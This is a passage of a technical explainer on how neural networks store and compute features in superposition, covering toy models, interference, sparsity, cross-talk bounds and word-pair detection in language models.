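# Representational versus computational superposition in neural networks

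## Features, neurons and sparsity

A feature is a property of the input, such as "the text is French", whose value a neural network represents or computes. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. Can it also compute more new features than it has neurons from features represented this way?

Storing features in superposition is called representational superposition, and computing with them is called computational superposition, or computation in superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on synthetic data to study both in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and much of the vocabulary in later work comes from that paper. Both topics are part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does from its internal numbers. This would be much easier if every neuron stood for one feature. Some neurons do, and Barez,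 Wu and colleagues (2026) describe early examples in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers inspecting single neurons by hand found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, however.

### Feature directions

When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the layer's activations. A layer with two of them places every input at a point in a plane, and a layer with 768 places it at a point in a 768-dimensional activation space. The usual assumption about this space is that features are directions in it. Each feature k has a fixed vector φ_k, its feature direction, and an input on which the feature has the value f_k adds that vector, multiplied by f_k, to the activations. The activation vector is then a sum over all features:

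a = Σ f_k φ_k

An inactive feature, one with the value zero, adds nothing.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the sum with colours. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to store how much red, green and blue a colour contains, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Red could take the first coordinate and blue the second. Those two features would be axis-aligned, each with a coordinate of its own, and green would have no place at all. The alternative is to spread three directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

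- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

A purple with red and blue at full strength then has the activation vector (1/2, −√3/2).

The classic evidence that real networks fit this picture comes from word embeddings, the vectors by which language models represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". According to Elhage and colleagues, only the step from feature values to activations is linear. The feature itself may be a complicated function of the input (no weighted sum of pixels detects a dog). In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) mention two kinds of exception, quantities that vary along curves in activation space and concepts that span several dimensions. Nanda (2022), in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls the notion of a feature "a fuzzy and non-rigorous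 idea" best conveyed by examples.

### Interference and the ReLU neuron

A later layer that needs to know how much red a colour contains has only the two coordinates to go on. The simplest readout is a dot product of the activation vector with the red direction, which gives

red − ½ green − ½ blue.

The first term is the signal. The other two are interference, the unwanted contribution of other active features, and they appear because the three directions are not perpendicular. For pure red at full strength, the red readout is correctly 1, but the green and blue readouts are both −1/2 instead of 0.

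A neuron can remove this interference. A neuron is one unit of a layer. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The function here is always the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Three ReLU neurons, one for each dot product, turn 1, −1/2, −1/2 into 1, 0, 0. Shi and colleagues point out that, for the same triangle of directions, recovery is exact for any single active feature at any strength, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

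Neurons can also compute something new. Take a neuron with weights (1, −√3) and bias −1. Applied to the stored colour, it returns

ReLU(red + blue − 2 green − 1).

If each primary is either fully on or off, and no more than two are on, the output is 1 for purple and 0 for everything else. The neuron computes "red and blue" from the two coordinates the primaries share, without first recovering each primary. It detects only purple, so yellow and cyan would each need a similar neuron. The harder question is whether a layer can detect all the mixtures with fewer neurons than there are mixtures.

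The networks in this field mostly have one hidden layer of such neurons. The input x goes through a matrix of weights, then the ReLUs, then a second matrix:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), y = Uh + c

Without the ReLUs, the two matrices would multiply into a single matrix, and the network could compute only weighted sums. This is why the neurons count as the scarce resource in a computation.

### Sparsity

The colour code fails when colours mix freely. With red and green both at full strength, the three dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLUs return the right two primaries at half their true strength. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of a dark red, with red at 1/3 and the rest at 0, and a salmon, with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3. Both have the activation vector (1/3, 0), so no decoder can tell them apart. The same is true of black and white (all three colours at full strength),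 which both have the vector (0, 0).

The code works when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. If at most two primaries are active, the collisions disappear. The three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and the wedge containing a vector identifies the active pair. The vector's two coordinates then give two equations for the two strengths. This decoding requires more computation than a dot product and a ReLU, which suffice only when one primary is active. The two-primary limit also excludes salmon and white, which need all three primaries.

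Some authors set a hard limit on the number of active features, as above. Others, including Elhage and colleagues, make each feature active at random with a small probability, so bad combinations are possible but rare. Nanda considers two features that point in opposite directions and cancel when both are present. If each is active on 1% of inputs, the shared dimension is useful on about 2% of inputs and fails on 0.01%.

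Olah (2023) explains in *Distributed Representations* why sparsity lets a space represent more features. If features can occur in every combination, each combination needs its own distinguishable place, and together they fill the space. If most combinations never occur, the places they would have taken can be used for other features. Specifying which 100 of 16,000 features are active takes fewer than 900 bits, whereas specifying an arbitrary subset takes 16,000.

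Figures of that size come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn many directions from a model's recorded activations and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses autoencoders with about 32,000 learned features for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions, and about 16,000 for a model from Google's Gemma family with 2,304 dimensions. On average, between 59 and 141 of the 16,000 are active at a time, depending on the layer. These figures don't measure how many features the models really have, because researchers choose the number of learned features, and the Gemma release treats the version whose average is closest to 100 as standard. For a later Gemma generation, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives target averages from 10–20 up to 60–150, depending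 on the variant. The figures do show that a few dozen directions out of many thousands can describe much of an activation vector.

### Polysemantic neurons

In the colour code, the first coordinate responds to all three primaries and the second to green and blue. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic, and such neurons are common. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, mentions vision neurons that fire for both poetry and dice. Chan also mentions an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. A short explanation captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them.

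A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose two features in two dimensions each have their own neuron, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The first neuron then carries (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so both neurons respond to both features. But there are no more features than dimensions, and the directions are still perpendicular, so a dot product with the first direction returns exactly f₁, without interference from f₂. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition should be defined by the angles between feature directions, which a rotation doesn't change, and not by how individual neurons respond.

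Superposition implies polysemanticity, because if a layer carries more features than it has neurons, at least some neurons must take part in several. But Chan lists other causes of polysemanticity. A network with four neurons, trained to approximate the product of two numbers x and y, ends up with neurons that respond to x + y or x − y. Someone who varies x and y separately will find every neuron mixed, although the problem has only two dimensions. Training can also mix features by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks wide enough to give each feature its own neuron, in which random starting weights put several features on one neuron and the training penalties kept them there. Chan thinks superposition probably explains a substantial share of observed polysemanticity, but nobody has measured the share in a large model.

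### Why the neuron axes matter in some layers

The rotation was harmless only because no ReLU followed it. Suppose only the second feature is active, with value 1. In the unrotated layer the activations are (0, 1), and a ReLU leaves them unchanged. In the rotated layer they are about (−0.71, 0.71), and the ReLU sets the first to zero. The two dot products are then both 1/2 instead of 0 and 1, so the first feature is read as partly active when it is inactive.

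A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and this singles out the neuron axes from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. A purely linear bottleneck, a narrow layer with only weighted sums before and after it, has none. One can rotate its activations at will and build the reverse rotation into the next weights, and the network's output will be the same for every input. In a bottleneck it therefore makes little sense to ask what the first coordinate stands for. (Nanda adds that common training methods and the rounding of numbers in a computer favour the coordinate axes slightly even there.)

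Experiments support this. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that applying random rotations inside trained networks raised the error about as much as leaving the affected layers untrained. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) investigated the cause by training small autoencoders on images with activation functions that act along axes other than the coordinate axes, in one case along 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons. The activations clustered around the new axes and showed no preference for the coordinate axes. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity creates the alignment, at least in small networks. However, Elhage and colleagues stress that features in a ReLU layer often do not align with single neurons.

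Nanda accordingly distinguishes superposition in a bottleneck, which serves for storage, from superposition among neurons, where the computing takes place.

### Notation and rates of growth

Papers on superposition use different symbols. Elhage and colleagues write m for the number of dimensions, while Shi and colleagues write d for the number of features. The table defines the symbols used here and gives their values for the colour code, read by dot products and ReLUs.

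| Symbol | Meaning | In the colour code |
|---|---|---|
| m | number of input features | 3 |
| m′ | number of output features, the new ones a network computes | 3, for purple, yellow and cyan |
| d | number of dimensions or neurons in a layer, also its width | 2 |
| s | largest number of features active on one input | 1 for pure colours, 2 for mixtures of two |
| ε | error tolerance: how far a readout may lie from the true value | 0 at s = 1, 1/2 at s = 2 |

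Superposition is harder in two dimensions than in larger spaces, which have room for many almost perpendicular directions. Theorists therefore study how the required width d grows with the number of features m, and they state the results in big-O notation. The statement d = O(√m) means that, for some constant C and all large enough m, d is at most C√m. This bound doubles when the number of features quadruples. The symbol Ω gives a lower bound in the same sense, and Θ means that the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate. A tilde, as in Õ(√m), means that the formula also omits logarithmic factors, such as powers of log m.

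Such factors grow slowly but can be enormous at realistic sizes. One published bound on the width needed for computing in superposition grows only as the eighth power of log m. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features this power, with logarithms to base 2, is about 25 billion, far more than the number of features.

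## How more features than dimensions can be stored

Representational superposition requires overlapping feature directions and a decoder of a stated kind that recovers each feature to a stated accuracy. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, turn this into a formal definition for any chosen set of features. The direction of every feature must have a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder must reach a required score on all of them. A decoder is any rule that turns the activation vector into estimates of the feature values. Its score on a feature is

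R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature).

A perfect decoder has R² = 1, and one that ignores the activations and always guesses the feature's average has R² = 0.

The overlap condition excludes the rotated code of the previous section because its feature directions were perpendicular, even though its neurons were polysemantic. The recovery condition excludes layers with so many directions that no decoder can tell the features apart. However, two features with slightly overlapping directions in a layer of a thousand dimensions would meet both conditions. Shi and colleagues therefore also calculate the ratio of recoverable features to dimensions. Only a ratio above one means that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

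This definition averages the error over inputs, while stricter standards limit it on every input. The type of decoder also matters. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear if a decoder that computes a weighted sum plus a constant reaches the required score, and non-linear if only other decoders reach it.

### The reconstruction model

To find out whether training produces such codes, Elhage and colleagues built a network whose only task is to store a list of features and return it:

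h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the values of m features, and h has only d dimensions. Column k of the matrix W is the feature direction φ_k, so Wx is the usual sum of feature directions. The transposed matrix Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each direction. The output for feature i is then

x′_i = ReLU( |φ_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (φ_i·φ_j) x_j + b_i ),

which contains the signal, the interference and a bias. The ReLU acts only on the output. The hidden layer is a linear bottleneck, so the model isolates storage from computation.

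In the synthetic training data, each feature is independently zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where the importance I_i weights the error on feature i.

In a network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance, the number of features stored depended on sparsity. When all features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, it stored four of them as two antipodal pairs (pairs of opposite directions). At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger versions, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 in 20, behaved similarly. A version with d dimensions and no ReLU stored only the d most important features, whatever the sparsity.

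Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the loss into two parts. For the linear version it is roughly

Σ I_i (1 − |φ_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (φ_i·φ_j)².

Storing another feature reduces the first sum, but any overlap increases the second. In a linear network, the overlap raises the loss at least as much as the extra feature lowers it, so storing more than d features never helps. With a ReLU, when only feature i is active and has value 1, the interference on an inactive feature j adds ReLU(φ_i·φ_j + b_j)² to the loss instead of (φ_i·φ_j)². A negative dot product adds nothing, which is why opposite directions work so well. A slightly negative bias also cancels small positive dot products. It lowers the output of active features too, which the trained networks offset with longer feature directions.

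This saving applies fully only when one feature is active. When several are active, interference also distorts the active ones, as it did in the colour code, but sparsity makes such inputs rare. If five features are each zero on 90% of inputs, about 33% of inputs have exactly one active feature and about 8% have more.

When all features were equally important, the trained networks arranged them in regular shapes such as antipodal pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to their toy model. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost zero length, although all features had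 the same statistics. The number of stored features exceeded d at every width they tried, and above a critical width the network stored all 10,000. The critical width grows roughly as s log(m/s), where s is here the average number of active features, so a narrower layer can store every feature when inputs are sparser. Above the critical width, the error falls in proportion to 1/d.

### Two features in one dimension

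The smallest case is Nanda's pair of opposite features, which share one dimension. With φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = −1, the layer contains the single number h = f₁ − f₂. Shi and colleagues work through this code for features that are either 0 or 1, each active with probability p independently of the other. There are four possible inputs:

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Best linear estimate of f₁ | ReLU estimate of f₁ |
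|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1−p)² | 0 | p | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1−p) | 1 | p + ½ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1−p) | −1 | p − ½ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | p | 0 |

The best linear decoder estimates f₁ as p + h/2. It can only rescale h and shift it, and half of the variance of h comes from f₂. Each feature has variance p(1−p), so h has variance 2p(1−p), and the covariance of f₁ with h is p(1−p). The score of the best linear decoder is the squared correlation:

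R² = [p(1−p)]² / [p(1−p) · 2p(1−p)] = ½

The probability p cancels. However sparse the features are, a linear decoder leaves half the variance of each unexplained.

The ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Its score is therefore

R² = 1 − p² / [p(1−p)] = 1 − p/(1−p).

The ReLU decoder recovers about 89% of the features' variance when each feature is active on 10% of inputs, and 99% when each is active on 1%. As the probability p that a feature is active falls, the variance shrinks in proportion to p, but the ReLU decoder's error shrinks in proportion to p². The linear decoder's error is always half the variance.

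The antipodal code has a lower error than storing only one feature when the features are sparse enough. A network that keeps f₁ exactly and always outputs 0 for f₂ has an expected total squared error of p. The antipodal code with the ReLU decoder has an error of 2p², which is smaller when p is below ½. If the one-feature network instead outputs the average value p for f₂, its error falls to p(1−p), and the antipodal code has the lower error only when p is below ⅓. Elhage and colleagues trained many networks of this size while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The trained networks switched abruptly between dropping a feature and storing both as an antipodal pair.

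However, the code gives "both active" and "both inactive" the same h, so it loses the logical AND of the two features. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to recorded activations. Such a probe would score only ½ here on a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly, so a low score does not show that the feature is absent.

### When interference helps

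The features in the example were independent. If two features always take the same value, a layer can store both as h = f₁ + f₂ and recover each exactly as h/2. Half of each readout then comes from the other feature, but this interference adds no error because the two values are equal.

Prieto and colleagues show that autoencoders can learn to exploit this, using 12 synthetic features with correlations arranged in a circle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, even the ReLU version arranged its directions in a circle and relied on helpful interference. With six to ten dimensions, it used antipodal pairs instead, as in the experiments with independent features.

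They then trained the reconstruction model on real text. Each feature stood for one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words such as "the", and had a value of 1 if the word occurred in a passage. "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas", and related words formed clusters in a layer of 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. This is probably because exploiting correlations takes less total weight than filtering interference with a ReLU, which needs a direction of about unit length for every feature. Most theory still assumes that features are unrelated, in which case interference is only noise.

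### Almost perpendicular directions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are almost perpendicular. If we draw two unit vectors at random in 1,000 dimensions and rotate the space so that the first lies along a coordinate axis, their dot product is one coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's 1,000 coordinates sum to 1, so they average 1/1,000, and the dot product has a typical size of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, compared with ½ in the colour code.

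Suppose ten features are active, each with value 1, and a linear readout checks an eleventh, inactive feature. Each active feature shifts the readout by about 0.03, up or down at random, so the shifts partly cancel and their typical total is √10 × 0.03, or about 0.1. The error for an active feature is slightly smaller because only nine others interfere with it. Active features therefore read as about 1 and inactive ones as about 0, with errors of around 0.1. If the active values are always near 1, a ReLU with a negative bias can set most of the inactive readouts to exactly 0.

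How many directions fit? The probability that the dot product of two random unit vectors exceeds t in size is at most 2 exp(−dt²/2). Among m vectors there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds t is below m² exp(−dt²/2). This is less than 1 as long as

m ≤ exp(dt²/4),

so a set of that many directions with all dot products at most t must exist. The number grows exponentially with d. The same conclusion follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that any m points fit into a space whose dimension is proportional to log m with almost unchanged distances between them. Applied to m perpendicular unit vectors, it gives m almost perpendicular ones.

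In 1,000 dimensions, the formula guarantees about six billion directions for t = 0.3 and 22,000 for t = 0.2. For t = 0.1 it guarantees only 12, fewer than the 1,000 perpendicular directions the space already has.

Interference from several active features adds up, so small dot products between pairs are not enough by themselves. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) keeps every dot product below ε/s, so the total error stays below ε even if all s active features shift a readout in the same direction. With this bound, the formula above requires about 22,000 dimensions for a million features, with ten active at once and an error of at most ½.

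Such an alignment of errors is very unlikely for any particular input. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes one set of s active features in advance and draws the directions at random. Without other noise, all m readouts are then accurate to within ε, except with probability δ, if

d ≥ (2s/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

For the same million features and a 1% chance of failure, about 1,500 dimensions are enough for a typical combination of ten features. A guarantee for every possible combination requires 22,000.

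Ivanitskiy and colleagues show the same contrast for the ReLU decoder in a small code with 50 directions in 25 dimensions. The dot product of any two directions is either 1/7 or −1/7. When three features are active with value 1, the readout is at most 3/7 for an inactive feature and at least 5/7 for an active one, so a suitable negative bias always separates them. With four active features, both bounds are 4/7 and some combinations fail. However, the researchers show an input with six active features that the network decodes correctly.

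In the one-dimensional code, the ReLU raised R² from ½ to nearly 1. It helps much less when the decoder must correctly decode every combination of up to s active features. Garg and colleagues prove that, in that case, adding a bias and an activation function to a linear readout does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can store.

### The floor on linear cross-talk

So far, each readout has used the feature's own direction, but other readout vectors can do better. For example, the feature directions (1, 0) and (½, √3/2) are 60 degrees apart. The readout vector (1, −1/√3) has dot product 1 with the first and 0 with the second, so it recovers the first feature without interference. Garg and colleagues therefore separate the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it. To keep interference low, each readout vector must be nearly perpendicular to the *other*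 features' directions.

With more features than dimensions, no choice of readout vectors removes all interference. Scale every readout so that it responds with exactly 1 to its own feature, and let cross-talk mean its response to another feature at value 1. Averaged over all ordered pairs of different features, the squared cross-talk is at least

(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

The proof is short. Write the response of readout i to feature j as the entry M_ij of an m × m matrix M.

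1. The readouts receive only the d numbers in the layer, so M has rank at most d.
2. The diagonal entries are all 1, so their sum, the trace of M, is m.
3. A matrix of rank at most d satisfies (trace)² ≤ d × (sum of all squared entries). The reason is that it has at most d nonzero singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. The trace is at most their sum, and the squared entries add up to the sum of their squares. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the result.
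4. The squared entries of M therefore sum to at least m²/d. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves at least m(m−d)/d for the m(m−1) other entries, and division gives the floor.

The colour code reaches this floor because its dot products are −½, and the square of −½ is ¼ = (3−2)/(2×2). The code with 50 directions in 25 dimensions also reaches its floor, which is 1/49. For readouts along the features' own directions, the bound belongs to a family that Lloyd Welch published in 1974. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) derives the whole family geometrically and shows that only tight frames, which are sets of vectors that cover all directions of the space evenly, can reach these bounds.

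The floor on squared cross-talk hardly limits the number of features, because it approaches 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, as the number of features grows. With 1,000 dimensions, the floor is 0.0009 for 10,000 features and 0.001 for ten million. Both correspond to a typical cross-talk of about 0.03, the same as for random vectors.

### Random codes already reach the floor

Random codes also come close to the floor, so closeness to the floor is not evidence that training finds an efficient arrangement of features, although researchers have treated it as such. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) generated seven random codes with the same numbers of features and dimensions as published ones. With the best linear readouts, the random codes' average squared cross-talk was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the floor.

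The explanation involves a quantity called leverage. The leverage of feature i is

h_i = φ_iᵀ (WWᵀ)⁻¹ φ_i,

a number between 0 and 1 that is high when few other features share its direction. If the directions span the whole space, the leverages always sum to d, and the best linear readout of feature i has a total squared cross-talk of 1/h_i − 1. The average over all features is lowest when the leverages are equal, and only then does the code reach the floor. In the colour code each leverage is ⅔. Suppose instead that red keeps the first dimension to itself while green and blue both point along the second. The leverages are then 1, ½ and ½, and the average squared cross-talk is ⅓, or 1.33 times the floor. Random directions spread evenly over a large space, so their leverages are nearly equal without any training.

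A code can reach the floor without its features being readable. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a code that assigns several features to each coordinate axis. All its leverages are equal and it reaches the floor exactly, but no decoder can tell apart the features that share an axis.

They also measured 40 published sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from weight matrices of a language model. All 40 were further from the floor than random codes of the same shape, at 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the floor's value. Their geometry also guarantees that at least one feature becomes unreadable by every linear rule with 4 to 40 fewer active features than in the matching random code. This guarantee concerns the worst feature and the worst input, so ordinary use may be less affected.

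The uneven leverage might have been a side effect of fitting sparse autoencoders. To check this, Borobia and colleagues compared autoencoders for a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, with others that the research group EleutherAI had trained in the same way on a copy of the model with random weights. The autoencoders for the random copy were almost at the floor (1.0038 to 1.0065), and those for the real model were further above it in all ten layers. This suggests that the excess comes from what the model learned. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and learned directions that never become active on real text also affect the leverages.

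## What separates storing features from computing new ones

A layer stores features if its readouts return, to a stated accuracy, the values of the features f₁ to f_m already present in its input. It computes new features if its readouts return new values g₁ to g_m′, each a nonlinear function of the old ones, such as "f₁ and f₂ are both active". Storage is in superposition when m exceeds the number of dimensions, and computation is when m′ exceeds the number of neurons.

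The functions have to be nonlinear because a readout can form weighted sums without any neurons. The logical AND of two Boolean features (features that are either 0 or 1) shows how far a weighted sum falls short. Any function L(f₁, f₂) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + c satisfies

L(0,0) + L(1,1) = L(1,0) + L(0,1).

For the AND, the left side should be 1 and the right side 0. The errors on the four inputs must make up this difference, so at least one of them is ¼ or more. The sum ½f₁ + ½f₂ − ¼ achieves this minimum, with an error of ¼ on every input. A single neuron, ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), computes the AND exactly. The argument assumes that both features can be active at once. Otherwise, the AND is always 0 and does not need to be computed.

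### How the two terms arose

Most of the experiments by Elhage and colleagues in 2022 concern how networks store features. Later in the paper, they propose that networks can also "perform computation entirely in superposition rather than just using it as storage", and test this with a network that outputs the absolute values of its inputs.

Nanda coined the names "bottleneck superposition" for storage and "neuron superposition" for computation. Nanda found bottleneck superposition unsurprising, since a model with 50,000 vocabulary items and 768 dimensions almost has to represent more features than it has dimensions. Nanda left open whether neuron superposition is harder for a real model.

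*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the names "representational superposition" and "computational superposition" in an appendix. It describes representational superposition as compression, in which the model has already computed a feature and only needs to recover it later. In computational superposition, a model can "extract or compute with" more features than it has neurons. This wording is loose, because a single neuron that checks whether at least two of a hundred features are active computes with a hundred features but produces only one new feature.

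In *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (January 2024), Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni studied theoretically how networks compute on stored features, which they wrote had previously been understood only for a few very specific tasks. In their universal AND problem, one layer must compute the AND of every pair of m Boolean features, up to a small error, using as few neurons as possible. ANDs are a natural choice because any Boolean function is a weighted sum of ANDs of different numbers of inputs. For example, "exactly one of f₁ and f₂" equals f₁ + f₂ − 2(f₁ AND f₂).

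Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) developed these notes into formal theorems that August in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They contrast representational superposition, which only passes information through a bottleneck, with computation in which superposition makes the task more efficient. Later authors have proposed competing formal definitions. The theory of storage is still much better developed than the theory of computation. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) describe representation in superposition as fairly well understood, unlike computation, and note that computation in superposition arises through training instead of hand design in few toy models.

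### Word pairs in language models

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for computational superposition in seven real language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so "social security" is two tokens. To recognise the phrase, a model must compute the AND of "the previous token is *social*" and "the current token is *security*".

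The researchers chose 21 word pairs whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For each pair, they collected 2,000 short passages that ended in the pair, 4,000 that ended in the first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended in a different word followed by the second word. They then searched for neurons that responded only to the full pair. Many single neurons did so almost perfectly on these passages, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fired for both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

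Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that responded to "social security" but mostly not to either word without the other. Some unrelated phrases activated individual neurons more strongly, but other phrases rarely activated all three. The sum of the three activations therefore separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed. Word pairs suit this kind of sharing well because only one pair can end at any given position, so two of these features are never active together. The researchers believed this was the first example of neuron superposition found in a real large language model.

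The experiment shows polysemantic neurons jointly detecting a nonlinear feature, but it doesn't show that the layer computes more features than it has neurons. The paper gives examples for all 21 pairs in the one-billion-parameter model, which has 8,192 neurons per layer. It supports the larger claim with an estimate that GPT-3 can probably recognise more people's names than it has neurons, roughly five million, and recognising a name spread over several tokens requires a nonlinear step. This is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many features any layer computes.

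Probe results also call for caution because Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features readable, provided that the inputs are sparse and axis-aligned. Their readout adds up the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the others. If only one of the two features is active, both groups respond equally on average and cancel. If both are active, the same-sign group responds more strongly. A probe can therefore find a word pair that training never taught the layer to detect and that no later layer uses. However, the random-weight readout has to average over the whole layer, while three neurons were enough for "social security", which suggests that training did produce that detector.

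### Three places that can be crowded

Features can be crowded in three places in a layer's computation. The input code, the vector that the layer reads, is crowded if it holds more features than it has dimensions. The output code, the vector that receives the results, is crowded if it holds more new features than it has dimensions. The neurons are crowded if they compute more new functions than there are neurons, and only this kind of crowding makes the computation itself superposed.

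| Input code | Neurons | Output code | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate | separate | separate | one neuron for each AND |
| crowded | separate | separate | one neuron for each mixture in the colour code |
| separate | separate | crowded | one neuron for each AND, with the results squeezed into a narrow space |
| separate | crowded | separate | the absolute-value network |
| separate | crowded | crowded | shared neurons for ANDs of axis-aligned features |
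| crowded | crowded | crowded | shared neurons for ANDs of stored features |

A network can compute the AND of every pair of 100 axis-aligned features without superposition by giving each pair its own neuron. There are 4,950 pairs, so this takes 4,950 neurons of the form ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which compute all the ANDs without error.

The input code can be crowded while every function keeps its own neuron, as in the colour code. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a large version of this arrangement, with m Boolean features stored along random directions and a separate threshold unit computing the AND of each pair. Each unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum exceeds a set value and 0 otherwise. If log s is small compared with log m and the thresholds are well chosen, all the ANDs are very likely to be correct once the stored vector has somewhat more than 2s ln m dimensions.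 To leading order, reading the m features back takes the same number of dimensions. Computing on crowded inputs therefore needs hardly any extra dimensions in this setting, but it does need m(m−1)/2 units. The paper calls this computing in superposition because all the units read one crowded vector, but it does not meet the definition used here because no two functions share a unit.

Suppose that the 4,950 neurons for 100 features, one for the AND of each pair, write their results into a space of 1,000 dimensions, each along its own random direction. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03. If four input features are active, six ANDs are true, and the readout of a false one picks up interference of about √6 × 0.03, or 0.08. The results are in storage superposition, but each neuron still computes a single function.

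Layers in language models commonly have more neurons than output dimensions. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the 8,192 neurons of a layer write into a vector of 2,048 dimensions. Even if each neuron computed exactly one feature of its own, that vector would have to represent 8,192 features in 2,048 dimensions. Superposition in the vector is therefore not evidence that the neurons compute features jointly.

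Several ANDs can share a neuron. For example, 30 neurons can compute all 45 pairwise ANDs of ten Boolean features if at most two features are active at once. Each neuron takes four of the features as input and returns ReLU(their sum − 1), which is 1 if two of the four are active and 0 otherwise. The groups of four come from the Steiner system S(3,4,10), a combinatorial design in which any three of the ten features occur together in exactly one of the 30 groups. Any two features therefore occur together in exactly four groups.

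To read the AND of a pair, average the four neurons that read both of its features:

- If the pair is active, all four neurons return 1, and so does the average.
- If a different pair is active, the two pairs contain at least three features between them. Three features share only one group, so at most one of the four neurons returns 1, and the average is 0 or ¼.
- If fewer than two features are active, the average is 0.

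Subtracting ⅛ from the average leaves an error of exactly ⅛ on every input, which is half the smallest error that any weighted sum of the inputs can achieve. This guarantee depends on sparsity, because with a third active feature, the average for some false ANDs rises to ½. Hänni and colleagues use the same idea at scale, with random groups instead of a hand-picked design.

Here the 45 results exist only as overlapping patterns in 30 activations, so computing them with shared neurons automatically stores them in superposition. Another matrix can give each result its own coordinate, as in the absolute-value network, but it only forms weighted sums of the 30 activations, so it cannot remove all the interference. Vaintrob and colleagues don't expect real networks to contain such a wide output layer. They expect later parts of the network to read the results they need directly from the shared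 activations.

If one layer's output is in superposition, the next layer has to compute on inputs in superposition. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) notes that the 2022 work shows how to compress features and read them out, but not how to compute on them in compressed form; that work's absolute-value network receives each input on its own coordinate. Hänni and colleagues show how to compute ANDs on compressed features by multiplying the neurons' weight matrix by the matrix of readouts for the stored features. The product is a single weight matrix, so decoding takes no extra layer. However, each neuron then receives some interference along with its inputs, and the ReLU acts on both.

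### Sums of stored features

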